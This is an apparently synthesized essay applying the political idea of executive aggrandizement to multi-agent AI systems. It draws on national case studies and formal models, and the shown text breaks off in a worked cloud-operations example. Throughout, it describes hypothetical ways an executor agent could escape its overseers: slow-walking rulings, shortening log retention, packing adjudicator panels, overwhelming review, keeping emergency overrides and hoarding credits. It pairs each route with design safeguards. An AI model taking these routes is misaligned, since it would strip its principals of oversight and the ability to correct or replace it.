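# Executive aggrandizement in multi-agent AI systems when one role controls tools and resources

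## Executive aggrandizement and the roles in a multi-agent AI system

In executive aggrandizement, whoever holds executive power weakens the bodies meant to check it, step by step and often by legal means. Political scientists use the term for elected presidents and prime ministers who keep the legislature and the courts but make them less and less able to refuse. Some engineers now want to govern groups of AI agents with the same three branches, so the term is relevant to software too. An AI agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act, see what happened and act again, and a multi-agent system is several of these working on connected tasks. *Agoran* (2025), a design for automating mobile-phone networks, has a legislative, an executive and a judicial branch, all run by AI. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents legislate, ordinary software executes and humans judge.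 However the roles are divided, some part of the system has to hold the passwords and the money, and it is usually the part that acts.

### Bermeo's definition

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, coined the term "executive aggrandizement" while classifying six ways people inside a state dismantle a democracy. The crudest is the coup, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally remove the sitting executive. In what Bermeo calls promissory coups, the plotters promise prompt elections and a better democracy afterwards. These made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent after it. In an executive coup (also "self-coup", or *autogolpe*), a freely elected president suspends the constitution and seizes all power at once. That happened in five democracies in the 1990s but in only one, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Two more forms concern elections. Open fraud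 on polling day has declined, while strategic manipulation has grown. In strategic manipulation, an incumbent tilts the contest long before the vote, for example by keeping rivals off the ballot or packing the electoral commission.

Executive aggrandizement is the sixth. The executive stays in office and slowly removes checks one at a time through legal channels: a referendum, a new constitutional assembly, or a court or legislature where the executive's supporters already have a majority. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is either put to some sort of vote or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, so the executive can present it as the people's will. Aggrandizement often accompanies election manipulation, which targets the contest for office, but it weakens the institutions that can block the winner's decisions.

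Moving slowly helps the executive as much as acting legally does, because there is no single day on which aggrandizement obviously happens. Bermeo points out that a new rule for appointing electoral commissioners is too dull to draw mass protests, and the judges and journalists who do object are easy to dismiss as a special interest. Established democracies also change such rules often, so opponents have trouble proving bad intent behind any single change.

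Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, defines executive aggrandizement more tightly so that cases can be counted. A leader must try, at roughly the same time, to weaken both horizontal accountability (to courts, legislatures and auditors) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition), without suspending democratic institutions altogether. An attack on only one of the two might be ordinary institutional tinkering. Laebens found 26 cases in democracies from 1989 to 2019. Only a minority ended in democratic breakdown, and in most cases the leader eventually left office. These results are less bleak than famous examples such as Hungary and Turkey suggest, and earlier researchers had mostly studied cases that went badly. Studies of AI agents should therefore record both attempts at aggrandizement and whether they succeed.

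The executive here is an AI agent, and the bodies it might weaken are other parts of the same system. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a different danger, in which a human president gains power by using AI.

### Separation of powers, and checks and balances

A designer can build separation of powers without checks and balances, or the reverse, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Separation of powers is a set of prohibitions. Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, counts six, because the legislature, the executive and the courts must each refrain from using the powers of the other two. Checks and balances instead give each branch a limited role in the others' work, such as a president's veto over bills or a senate's trial of an impeached official. Sunstein notes that the six prohibitions have nothing to do with checks and balances,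 and the US Constitution mixes the two.

Opponents of the proposed US Constitution complained that it blended the legislative, executive and judicial powers. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) agreed that putting all three powers in the same hands would be "the very definition of tyranny". But he argued that Montesquieu's maxim about separating the powers forbade only giving the whole power of one branch to those who hold the whole power of another. It allowed the branches "partial agency" in one another's acts, and Madison showed that none of the state constitutions kept the branches fully apart. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he argued that the separation would not last without some mixing, because written boundaries are mere "parchment barriers" against a branch that is expanding its power.

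*The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788) sets out conditions for restraining a branch of government that are concrete enough to check in a software design. Each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. No branch should depend on another for its pay, or its independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". To resist a gradual concentration of power, the people in each branch also need the means to push back and a personal motive for doing so, which Madison described as ambition counteracting ambition. An AI system can copy the means fairly easily, but the motive is harder to copy because a language model assigned to judge may have no stake in the standing of its office. If it has none, the system lacks one of the two things Madison thought each branch needed to resist the others.

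Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 78*, described what each branch has to fight with. The executive holds the sword. The legislature holds the purse and writes the rules. The courts have neither, only judgment, and they need the executive's help even to give their rulings any effect. Hamilton thought this made the judiciary by far the weakest branch, which is why he wanted judges to keep their posts for as long as they behaved well: a temporary appointment would leave them anxious to please whoever renewed it. (That is a reason to be careful about rotating the judge along with everybody else.)

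Madison thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch in a republic, partly because it alone had "access to the pockets of the people" and could influence what the other branches earned. His ranking assumed an executive limited "both in the extent and the duration of its power". In the usual agent system, though, the acting agent controls both the tools and the resources, and often nothing limits its term. If control of money makes a branch dangerous, as Madison's argument implies, then the danger in such a system comes from the executive.

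### The roles and an example

The *rule-maker* is the agent role that writes or amends the rules the other agents must follow. The *executor* acts on the world and holds the tools, credentials, computing capacity or budget. The *adjudicator* decides whether an action broke the rules and what the consequences are. The *principal* is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can replace the agent. One model may fill two of these roles, and several agents may share one. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses "logic monopoly" for the case in which a single agent plans, executes and evaluates its own actions, a small-scale version of what Madison called tyranny. Aggrandizement is one way a system that began with separate roles can gradually reach that state.

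An *actuator* is any means by which an agent changes something outside its own reasoning, including a payment key, a deployment tool or a robot arm. Resources are what the agent uses up or draws on when it acts, such as money, computing capacity, storage and the services of other agents. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything an agent can reach, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. Action space is a better measure of power than the number of models involved. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, a system's capacity for real-world harm depends on its tool permissions and its loop of repeated action, and a large group of models that only pass messages to each other may be able to do very little. A rule-maker and an adjudicator without actuators can only pass messages, so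 both depend on the role that controls the tools to carry out their decisions, as Hamilton said the courts depend on the executive.

Suppose a company has three agents run its cloud operations, the rented servers that host its website and databases. The company is the principal. The rule-maker writes the rules on which changes need a second look, at what hours the database may go offline and what the budget may be spent on. The executor holds the deployment keys, the administrator passwords and 10,000 compute credits a week, each worth a fixed amount of server time. The adjudicator reads the logs, decides whether a change broke a rule and orders a remedy, such as having the executor undo the change or lose a permission. In the simplest version, the credits arrive every Monday, unspent credits carry over, permissions stay until somebody removes them, and the same agent remains executor indefinitely.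 This setup already has a weakness, because only the executor has the deployment keys, so an order to undo a change goes to the agent that made it.

The company could change this arrangement in four ways. Under *purse control*, the executor may spend only what another role has granted, for stated purposes and a stated time. For example, the rule-maker might release 7,000 credits for serving customers and 3,000 for backups, to be used this week only. *Role rotation* replaces the holder of a role after a fixed or random term, so a different agent might take over the keys every month. An *accumulation cap* limits the resources, tasks or permissions that one agent may hold or carry over, for example to 12,000 credits at any time. *Expiry* makes a permission or grant lapse unless another role renews it.

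### What counts as aggrandizement among agents

The executor aggrandizes itself when it gains lasting influence over what the rules say or how the adjudicator decides cases. Madison argues similarly in *The Federalist 48* that no branch should have, "directly or indirectly", an overruling influence over the others. Indirect influence matters most with agents, because an executor can shape a rule without voting on it.

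The executor aggrandizes itself when it gains power over the other two roles, not when its workload grows. If the company's traffic triples and the rule-maker raises the weekly grant to 30,000 credits, the executor is three times as busy but has no more say over the rule-maker or the adjudicator. It does gain power if the rule-maker, knowing little about the servers, asks it to draft the rules and after a few months passes the drafts unread. It also gains power if it takes over log storage and chooses which logs to keep, because the adjudicator then judges the executor on evidence the executor selected. The same is true if the executor pays for the adjudicator's servers out of its own credits, because the adjudicator then depends on it for funding, which is the kind of dependence Madison's point about pay concerns. All of these would be aggrandizement even if the budget stayed at 10,000 credits.

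"Lasting" also excludes some cases. An executor that overrides a rule for an hour during an outage and then gives the power back has not aggrandized itself, but one whose emergency override never lapses may well have. An *authority claim* is a smaller event than aggrandizement. It is an action or request by which the executor asserts a power that nobody has yet granted it, such as asking for permanent access to the logging system or quietly using a password found in a configuration file. An observer can count claims whether or not they succeed, but the count does not measure aggrandizement, because the rule-maker may refuse every claim, and an executor that makes none may still gain influence that other agents give it unasked.

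The counterpart to Laebens's vertical accountability here is the principal's ability to replace the executor. Unlike an electorate, the company can act on any day it likes, but it has to know that something is wrong, and much of what it knows comes from the executor. It also needs a replacement that can run the servers. If only the executor knows how the servers fit together, it becomes hard to replace even though no rule has changed.

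### Accumulating power without wanting it

An agent could accumulate power without valuing it for its own sake. The usual explanation is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of capable agents would probably pursue them. Spare credits and broader permissions would help an executor whether it was told to make the website faster, cut the bill, or move everything to another data centre. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the idea a mathematical form, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Its result is roughly that, in a wide class of environments, the best course of action for a randomly drawn goal tends to lead towards states of high power. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework for groups of agents, repeats the standard extreme example of an agent that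 only calculates digits of pi but still has reason to acquire unlimited resources.

Researchers disagree about how much this thesis predicts about a real agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, no option counts as the more powerful one, so the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more where absolute or near-absolute power is within reach, but an agent with 10,000 credits a week is far from that position. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the usefulness of power doesn't determine how much of it an agent will pursue. Most people pursue some money, but very few rob banks for it. Both objections seem right, but they weaken predictions of global takeover more than the worry about the cloud executor,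 whose aggrandizement would need only a mild, steady preference for more slack.

Training may teach a model to prefer gaining resources, because resources often lead to useful results, and useful results earn reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that penalising this behaviour when someone notices it could end up rewarding models that do it discreetly.

The executor can also accumulate authority without any preference for it, because other parties grant it. If a job fails because the executor could not restart the database, the obvious fix is to add the permission. Because a missing permission makes a job fail while an unneeded one causes no visible problem, people add far more permissions than they remove over time. According to *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), authority can also widen when an agent delegates to a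 sub-agent with a different set of tools, unless explicit rules prevent it.

Reserves also build up without any wrongdoing. Suppose the cloud executor spends 9,000 of its 10,000 credits each week and carries over the rest. After nine weeks it has saved 9,000 credits, enough to run for a week without a new grant, and after thirty-six weeks it has enough for four. (In general, with a weekly grant $G$ and weekly spending $u$, the executor can go without funding for $n(G-u)/u$ weeks after $n$ weeks of saving.) An adjudicator would find nothing to object to in any single week, since the executor has only spent less than its grant. But if a rule-maker stopped the grants after week thirty-six to make the executor obey a ruling, it would wait four weeks before the executor ran short.

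## Case studies of executives that gained power over legislatures and courts

An executor with a large reserve of credits can wait out a rule-maker that stops its funding. Elected executives have gotten around the bodies that check them in other ways, six of which recur: acting first and leaving others to react, declining to enforce rulings, choosing the checking body's members or adding new ones, controlling the information it sees, cutting its money and staff, and keeping emergency powers after the emergency. Governments usually combine several of these methods, and Hungary's government used most of them after 2010.

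### Acting first

President Donald Trump asked the US Congress for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and in February 2019 it gave him $1.375 billion. On 15 February he declared a national emergency, which let him move military construction money to the project. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. He vetoed their resolution, and on 26 March the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency stayed in force until President Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

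Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, explain why presidents should usually win contests like this one. They treat the US Constitution as an incomplete contract that grants powers without defining their exact limits, so the branches fight over those limits as well as over policy. Running the government gives the president three advantages in that fight: he has discretion over daily decisions, he knows more than the other branches, and he can act first. Congress and the courts must then respond to something he has already done, and if they don't, he wins by default.

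Congress defends its powers poorly because it has hundreds of members, each trying to win re-election in a different place. All of them would gain from a stronger defence, but each does better by attending to local voters and leaving that work to colleagues. Members therefore judge a presidential order by whether their voters like the policy, and hardly at all by whether the president had the right to issue it. A majority that objects still has to get a bill through committees, both chambers and a probable veto, while the president only needs to stop it at one of those points. Congress has overridden about 7 percent of vetoes.

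Moe and Howell illustrate the advantage with a simple model, shown here with example numbers. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 100. The median member of Congress wants 40, the president wants 80, and the member who decides whether a veto survives wants 60. If current policy is 20 and only Congress can make law, Congress passes 40, and the president signs because he prefers 40 to 20. If he can act alone, he moves policy to 60 instead, 20 points closer to what he wants. Congress would like to bring it back to 40, but he vetoes the bill, and the member at 60 has no reason to override him. He can't keep policy above 60, because two-thirds of Congress would support pulling it back.

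The article offers a theory but does not test it. Moe and Howell think the model understates presidential power because it leaves out how hard it is for Congress to act at all. They also identify one large exception. When a president's action needs new money, Congress has to pass legislation before the action can go ahead, so congressional inaction works against him. They call this power over funding Congress's trump card, though presidents can often avoid it by using money they already have.

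Courts can reverse what an executive has already done, but they do so late. In February 2025, Trump began imposing tariffs under a 1977 emergency-powers law. Importers had paid them for a year by the time the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not give him the power to impose tariffs.

The cloud executor could move the customer database to another provider over a weekend and sign a twelve-month contract. The rule-maker can forbid further moves on Monday, but undoing this one would mean a day offline and a cancellation fee. To prevent this, the designer has to ensure that the executor's changes don't stand if the rule-maker does nothing, just as a president gets no new money if the legislature does nothing. If no existing rule covers a change, the system could reverse it after 48 hours unless the rule-maker approves it. Changes that cannot be reversed could require approval beforehand.

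### Declining to enforce rulings

Judgments of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal take effect when the government publishes them in the official journal. In October 2015 the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the tribunal. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won that month's election, and its new majority elected five judges of its own. On 3 December the tribunal held that parliament had lawfully elected three of the earlier five, but President Andrzej Duda never swore them in. Later that month parliament changed the tribunal's procedure in ways that would have severely slowed its work. The tribunal struck down the changes on 9 March 2016, but the government refused to publish the judgment, arguing that the tribunal should have followed the new procedure when reviewing it. The government published the judgment in June 2018, when PiS appointees already controlled the tribunal.

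The government owned the printing press, so nobody had to defy the judges openly. Moe and Howell call court decisions "meaningless slips of paper" until the executive carries them out, and they expect judges to anticipate this. A court that fears being ignored will choose its cases and word its rulings so that the executive is likely to comply, and it will tend to avoid disputes about executive power. An executive may therefore have a good record of compliance because the court has stopped demanding much of it.

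An adjudicator might order the cloud executor to undo a change that exposed customer records to a contractor. The executor could accept the order but put it at the bottom of its job queue, behind work that customers are waiting for. If the developers then tune the adjudicator to issue orders that get carried out, it may learn to stop issuing orders that the executor tends to delay.

The remedy is to give the adjudicator its own limited power to undo a change or suspend a key, but not to deploy anything. This power should be narrow because suspending the wrong key can take the website down. Without it, however, a ruling against the executor takes effect only if the executor carries it out.

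### Choosing or adding the members of the checking body

Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice had 20 judges in early 2004, and it did not always side with President Hugo Chávez. In August 2002 it had declined to try four officers accused of taking part in that April's coup against him. In May 2004 his narrow majority in the National Assembly passed a law that raised the number of judges to 32 and allowed a simple majority of the assembly to elect them. Five of the original seats were also vacant, so in December the assembly filled 17 of the 32 seats, enough to give his allies control. The effect lasted at least until August 2024, when the tribunal certified Nicolás Maduro's disputed re-election although the electoral authority had not published detailed results.

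Adding judges to a court takes a law, willing candidates and usually some months, but an executor that can start new agents might add adjudicators in minutes. If the company has a panel of three adjudicators deciding by majority, four more agents with the adjudicator's label would outvote them. The same method would work on a group of rule-makers that votes. An executor that handles software updates can also change the model or instructions behind an existing adjudicator, without adding any agents.

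Appointing judges gives presidents only imperfect control over courts. Moe and Howell describe appointment as an unenforceable contract, since a judge with a secure post can disappoint the president who chose them, as Earl Warren disappointed Eisenhower. An executor could remove most of that uncertainty by testing each candidate adjudicator on a thousand old cases and installing the one whose rulings it prefers.

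Only the principal should be able to add, replace or update rule-makers and adjudicators, and agents that the executor starts should have no vote. Limiting the number of agents is not enough, because the executor could replace existing agents without exceeding the limit.

### Controlling the information the checking body sees

Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, could order federal agencies to release documents they wanted to withhold. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador blocked two commissioners whom the Senate had chosen. Another commissioner's term ended on 31 March, leaving INAI with four of its seven members, one too few to hold a valid meeting. It could not decide appeals until August, when the Supreme Court let it meet with four. At the end of 2024 the governing party and its allies used their large majority to abolish INAI by constitutional amendment. Since March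 2025, people whose requests the federal government refuses have had to appeal to an office inside one of its own ministries.

This weakened the executive's critics without requiring it to falsify or hide any documents. The cloud executor could likewise weaken the adjudicator through a sensible decision, such as keeping logs for 7 days instead of 90 to save money on storage. If the adjudicator usually takes two weeks to open a case, the evidence will be gone before it starts looking.

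The servers should therefore write their logs directly to storage that the executor can't edit or delete, and someone else should decide how long to keep them. This protects the record, but it doesn't remove the advantage in expertise that Moe and Howell think executives have. An adjudicator with perfect logs may still not know what a change to the network settings does. It would need a copy of the system to test changes on, or advice from an agent that the executor did not choose.

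### Cutting money and staff

Economists at Hungary's independent Fiscal Council, created under a 2008 law, checked the government's budget figures for parliament. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The council criticised the new government's budget that autumn, and in December parliament abolished the council's staff. The council survived in name, with three members and, from 2012, the power to block a budget. In 2011 parliament also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which would have removed more than 200 of them within a year. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the measure down in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it that November, but many of the judges had already left and others had filled their senior posts.

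Bolton and Thrower's *Checks in the Balance* offers the most direct evidence that a legislature's resources affect its ability to constrain an executive. They define a legislature's capacity as its resources combined with its policymaking powers. They compare the US Congress over time, and they compare state legislatures using thousands of governors' executive orders. Presidents and governors who face a hostile legislature tend to bypass it by acting alone when its capacity is low, but a legislature with high capacity can hold them back. A written power to oversee the executive is therefore worth little to legislators who lack the staff to use it.

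Bolton and Thrower's evidence is observational and comes from one country. A state that funds its legislature well may differ in other ways that also restrain governors, so the size of the effect is hard to generalize. But the result qualifies Moe and Howell, who treat the weakness of Congress as inherent in any large elected body. If Bolton and Thrower are right, some of that weakness depends on a legislature's resources, which a designer can change.

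In the cloud example, the most obvious way for the executor to weaken review is to trim the adjudicator's server time to save credits. Less obviously, it could make more changes than the adjudicator can review, without touching the adjudicator's budget. Suppose the adjudicator can review 500 changes a week and the executor makes 400. If the executor splits its work into smaller pieces and makes 2,000 changes, the adjudicator can review only a quarter of them. The company could pay for the adjudicator directly and increase its funding with the number of changes the executor makes. It could also cap the executor's changes at the number the adjudicator can review.

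### Keeping emergency powers after the emergency

Part of the Turkish army attempted a coup on 15 July 2016. Five days later the government declared a three-month state of emergency, which let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's cabinet issue decrees with the force of law. Parliament, where his party had a majority, renewed it seven times. The authorities dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that it could not review emergency decrees. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that replaced the prime minister with a much stronger president. They elected Erdoğan to that office in June 2018. The emergency ended in July 2018, and within a week parliament passed a law that kept several of its powers for another three years, including the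 power to dismiss officials.

The end date on each extension of the emergency did little to limit the executive, because its own party controlled the parliament that voted on renewals and much of what the government did during the emergency outlasted it. Even if parliament had refused the seventh renewal, the judges would still have been out of office and the constitutional amendments still in force.

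During an outage, the cloud executor might get an emergency override that lets it skip review for a day. The next day it reports that the system is still unstable, and the rule-maker, which has no other source of information about stability, renews the override. It would be safer to base renewals on someone else's measurements and make each one harder to get than the last. Changes made under the override should also expire unless the rule-maker approves each one. Otherwise, an executor could create permanent accounts during a one-day override and keep them after the override ends on schedule.

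### How often executives succeed, and why

In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) studied sixteen countries whose elected governments eroded democracy. They explain this erosion in three stages, which may overlap. First, polarization divides a country into hostile camps and weakens the centre. An autocratic leader then wins executive office and a legislative majority. Finally, the leader attacks rights, courts and elections in small steps, which disorient and divide the people who might resist.

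Haggard and Kaufman give most weight to the legislature. An executive can do a lot of damage alone but needs a compliant legislature to change the important laws. According to a summary of the research from IGCC, a University of California institute, control of the legislature played a part in almost every case, with Brazil the main exception. This fits the cases above, where allied majorities enlarged Venezuela's tribunal, abolished INAI and renewed Turkey's emergency. In these countries the legislature mostly helped the executive, whereas Moe and Howell describe a legislature that fails to resist. For agents, the equivalent would be a rule-maker that approves whatever the executor drafts, and safeguards that rely on the rule-maker's approval would stop working.

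Estimates of how often democracy breaks down differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Most estimates use scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries every year.

| Study | Cases | What counts as a case | Democracies that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laebens | 26, from 1989 to 2019 | A leader tries to weaken both institutional checks and voters' control | A minority |
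| Kaufman | 24, up to 2024 | A significant fall from the country's peak score for liberal democracy | 12 |
| Williamson and colleagues | 35, from 1900 to 2022 | A fall of at least 0.10 in the score for electoral democracy, over three years or more, that did not start with a coup | 28 |

In *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Kaufman (2025) applied the same method to data up to 2024 and extended the earlier list from sixteen countries to 24. Half of the 24 became electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not really free and fair. The political scientist Susan Stokes used a different method and found nearly the same countries, so the list is probably sound.

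Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024), in *Democracy in Trouble*, report a much worse rate. They began with 92 episodes of decline in democracies and set aside 17 that were still going on. Democracy survived 10 of the remaining 75. Excluding short episodes and those that began with a coup or a suspended legislature left 35 cases of executive aggrandizement. Democracy survived seven of these. But a leader whose attempt fails early may never move the score by 0.10, so this method misses many of the failures that Laebens would count. The 80 percent breakdown rate (28 of 35) therefore applies to cases where the damage was already substantial, not to all attempts.

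Williamson and colleagues then paired five episodes in which democracy survived with the most similar episodes in which it broke down, matching on starting year and starting score. They paired South Korea (2008–2014) with Hungary (2006–2018), for example. Leaders in both groups behaved much alike. They restricted the media and civil society, and several filled oversight bodies with loyalists. Where democracy survived, the leader had made a serious mistake. Economic mismanagement or corruption led to street protests, and the leader overestimated their own popularity, underestimated the remaining checks, and lost office through an election or impeachment. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly escaped blame by turning the public against a common enemy. The researchers call these conclusions tentative, and the comparison covers only nine episodes. It still suggests that these democracies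 are a poor model for engineers to copy, since they survived only when the executive made a serious mistake.

Kaufman also reviews research on what protects democracies. One explanation is that economic development spreads money and organisation widely outside the state, which makes it harder for a leader to monopolise power. The equivalent for agents would be to keep some tools and credits with roles other than the executor, which is similar to the reasoning behind accumulation caps.

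### Hungary after the election of April 2026

In V-Dem's data, Hungarian democracy broke down in 2018. Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 and conceded the same night. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's summary. Magyar's victory was magnified by the electoral system, which Orbán had shaped for his own benefit (El País, *El monumental desafío de Péter Magyar para desmantelar la Hungría capturada*, 2026).

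The size of the win mattered because Orbán's appointees were still in office. Antena 3's *Câmpul minat” pregătit de Viktor Orban dacă pierde alegerile*, which relays a Politico analysis from before the vote, describes how they could have forced early elections. Three Fidesz loyalists on the budget council, with terms of six to twelve years, could reject a new government's budget, and President Tamás Sulyok, who was close to Fidesz, could then call the elections. Only a two-thirds majority in parliament could remove them, which required 133 of 199 seats, and Tisza had 141. Orbán's government had weakened the budget council's check on its own power in 2010, when the council lost its staff, but later left the council able to block its successor's budget. Bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) adds that the Constitutional Court could also have blocked reforms.

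OSW, a Warsaw research institute, says in *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) that Tisza's main aims are to dismantle the institutional basis of Orbán's system and restore the rule of law. In June parliament adopted a term limit for prime ministers that, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), applies retroactively and in practice keeps Orbán from returning to the job. Parliament removed Sulyok on 13 July, according to Euronews' *Hungarian parliament removes President Tamás Sulyok from office* (2026). A constitutional amendment then ended the terms of several constitutional judges. According to *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség* (2026) in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper that supports Fidesz, one judge left first, four more (including the court's president, Péter Polt) left on 1 September, and another was due to leave in November.

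On 15 September the Tisza majority elected five new judges for nine-year terms. Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026) reports that Fidesz walked out before the vote and called the process authoritarian, while local analysts considered the new judges independent. According to the article, the new age limit is 70, and only five judges loyal to Orbán are expected to remain by 2028.

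An age limit that removes another government's judges is uncomfortably close to what Fidesz did in 2011. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) calls the dismissals perilous but necessary. *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, was due to take up questions from both Sulyok and the government on 11–12 December. Tisza's measures were lawful and passed by an elected majority, but so are the measures in Bermeo's definition of aggrandizement, so legality doesn't settle whether Tisza's qualify. A better test will be whether the new court ever rules against Tisza on an issue that matters to the party.

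In Poland, Law and Justice (PiS) lost power after the October 2023 election, but the new coalition lacked the supermajority needed to override the president's vetoes or replace the Constitutional Tribunal's judges. In March 2024 the new government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, as PiS had done in 2016.

In both countries, the people repairing a captured court used methods that had helped to capture it, because the constitution gave them few others. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the power to replace an adjudicator for itself, outside the agent system, where neither the executor nor a later rule-maker can use it.

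### Where the parallel with agents breaks down

A president needs other people to print decrees, move money and guard buildings, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Williamson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that judges, civil servants and soldiers may help explain why some democracies narrowly survived. An executor that holds the deployment keys needs nobody's cooperation, and any helpers it starts may be copies of itself. This makes it more dangerous than a president with the same formal powers. A designer can restore some of this check by requiring two keys for important changes and giving the second to an agent that the executor doesn't control.

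The company, as principal, is in a much better position than a legislature. Moe and Howell write that Congress "cannot hire him, cannot fire him", yet must still trust the president to carry out the laws. The company can do both to its executor in an afternoon by revoking its credentials and starting another. This is probably the largest difference in favour of agent systems, but it depends on the company owning the master account. If the executor has created other keys, or signed contracts in accounts that only it can reach, revoking one credential may not end its access. The company also has to notice the problem before it can act, and the information route makes that harder.

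Moe and Howell's presidents seek power because they want to leave a legacy, and much of the pressure on the boundaries comes from that motive. An AI agent may have no such ambition. An executor without ambition might never deliberately take any of the six routes. If it crossed a boundary by accident, it would have no reason to hide the fact or to choose moments when nobody would object, so its mistakes should be easier to find. But Madison also relied on ambition to make the other branches resist, and a rule-maker without any may accept each overreach as the new status quo. A lack of ambition therefore makes deliberate aggrandizement less likely but accidental aggrandizement harder to stop. If only the executor acquires ambition, perhaps because its training rewards getting things done while the adjudicator's rewards agreement, the executor has a motive to seek power and the other roles lack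 the ambition to resist it.

A rule-maker that is a single agent also avoids the collective-action problem that weakens Congress. It has no districts to please and can respond to the executor within seconds. This removes a large part of Moe and Howell's argument, although the executor would still have more information and act first. Replacing the single rule-maker with a voting group to improve decisions may bring the collective-action problem back. If the group's members are all copies of one model, they may also miss the same errors, so ten votes could provide little more protection than one.

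The 28 democratic breakdowns in 35 cases can't be used to estimate how often an executor agent would come to dominate its rule-maker and adjudicator. The cases come from countries with parties, elections and polarized voters, and Haggard and Kaufman's explanation starts with polarization, which has no obvious equivalent among three agents running a company's servers. The ways executives gained power are more useful, because each depends on who controls something specific, such as the printing press, the number of judges or the logs, and a designer can check that before any agent starts work.

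## Formal models of authority, budgets and force

Hungary's government used most of the six routes at once, so we can't tell from its history which of them it needed. A formal model can isolate one route, but it omits nearly everything else, and its conclusions hold only if its assumptions do. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sorts recent models by who restrains the executive (voters, or other elites such as judges) and by what the executive wants (a safer hold on office, or wider powers). Only one model in its table has elites restraining an executive that wants wider powers, which is roughly the position of an executor facing an adjudicator.

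### A court that can stop the executive for good

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models two players, a politician and a court. In each period $t$, the politician claims an amount of authority $a_t$ over a policy area, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the court upholds or rejects the claim. The court's past rulings divide this range into a permitted set, which it must keep allowing, a forbidden set, which it must keep rejecting, and a remainder, which it can still decide freely.

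At the start, only 0 is permitted and nothing is forbidden. If the court upholds a claim of 0.4, everything up to 0.4 becomes permanently permitted. If it later rejects a claim of 0.7, the politician is limited to 0.4 in that period and everything above 0.4 becomes permanently forbidden, so a single refusal ends the politician's expansion.

The politician always prefers more authority. The court has an ideal level, $\kappa$, but wars, disasters and slumps move it up or down by a random shock $\theta_t$, which both players see before the claim. If $y_t$ is the authority in force after the ruling, the court's payoff for the period is

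$$U_C(y_t) = -(y_t - \kappa - \theta_t)^2.$$

The best possible score is 0, and squaring penalizes large misses much more than small ones. Shocks are symmetric around zero and independent across periods. Both players discount payoffs by a factor $\beta < 1$ per period.

This court is much stronger than the courts in the case studies. Everybody obeys it, it sees conditions as clearly as the politician does, and nobody can pack it or cut its budget. Even so, Howell and colleagues prove that the politician ends up with complete authority, with probability 1, in every equilibrium they consider. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone.) The court never refuses a claim, because the politician never claims more authority than the court will accept.

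Suppose the politician holds authority of 0.30 and claims 0.31 in calm times. Granting the claim harms the court very little, since it moves authority only 0.01 further from the court's ideal. Refusing it freezes authority at 0.30, and sooner or later an emergency will come in which the court would want the politician to have complete authority. The court's loss from granting shrinks towards zero as the claim gets smaller, but its loss from refusing does not. So there is always some claim small enough for the court to accept. The politician makes it, and the same reasoning applies in the next period from a higher level of authority. The court can refuse, a power the paper calls "a big club behind the door", but refusing would harm it more than accepting each small claim.

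### Three weeks on the cloud example

Let $a$ be the share of the company's systems that the executor may change without review. The adjudicator's ideal is 0.3, which is also the executor's current share. Conditions are calm ($\theta = 0$) in 90 weeks out of 100. In five weeks there is a severe outage ($\theta = 3$), and the adjudicator would want the executor to have full authority. In the other five there is a suspected break-in through the executor's account ($\theta = -3$), and the adjudicator would want it to have none. Each week counts half as much as the one before ($\beta = 0.5$), so all future weeks together count as much as the present one. The numbers are invented, and three types of week replace the paper's continuous range of shocks, but the payoff function and the rule for what the court accepts come from the paper.

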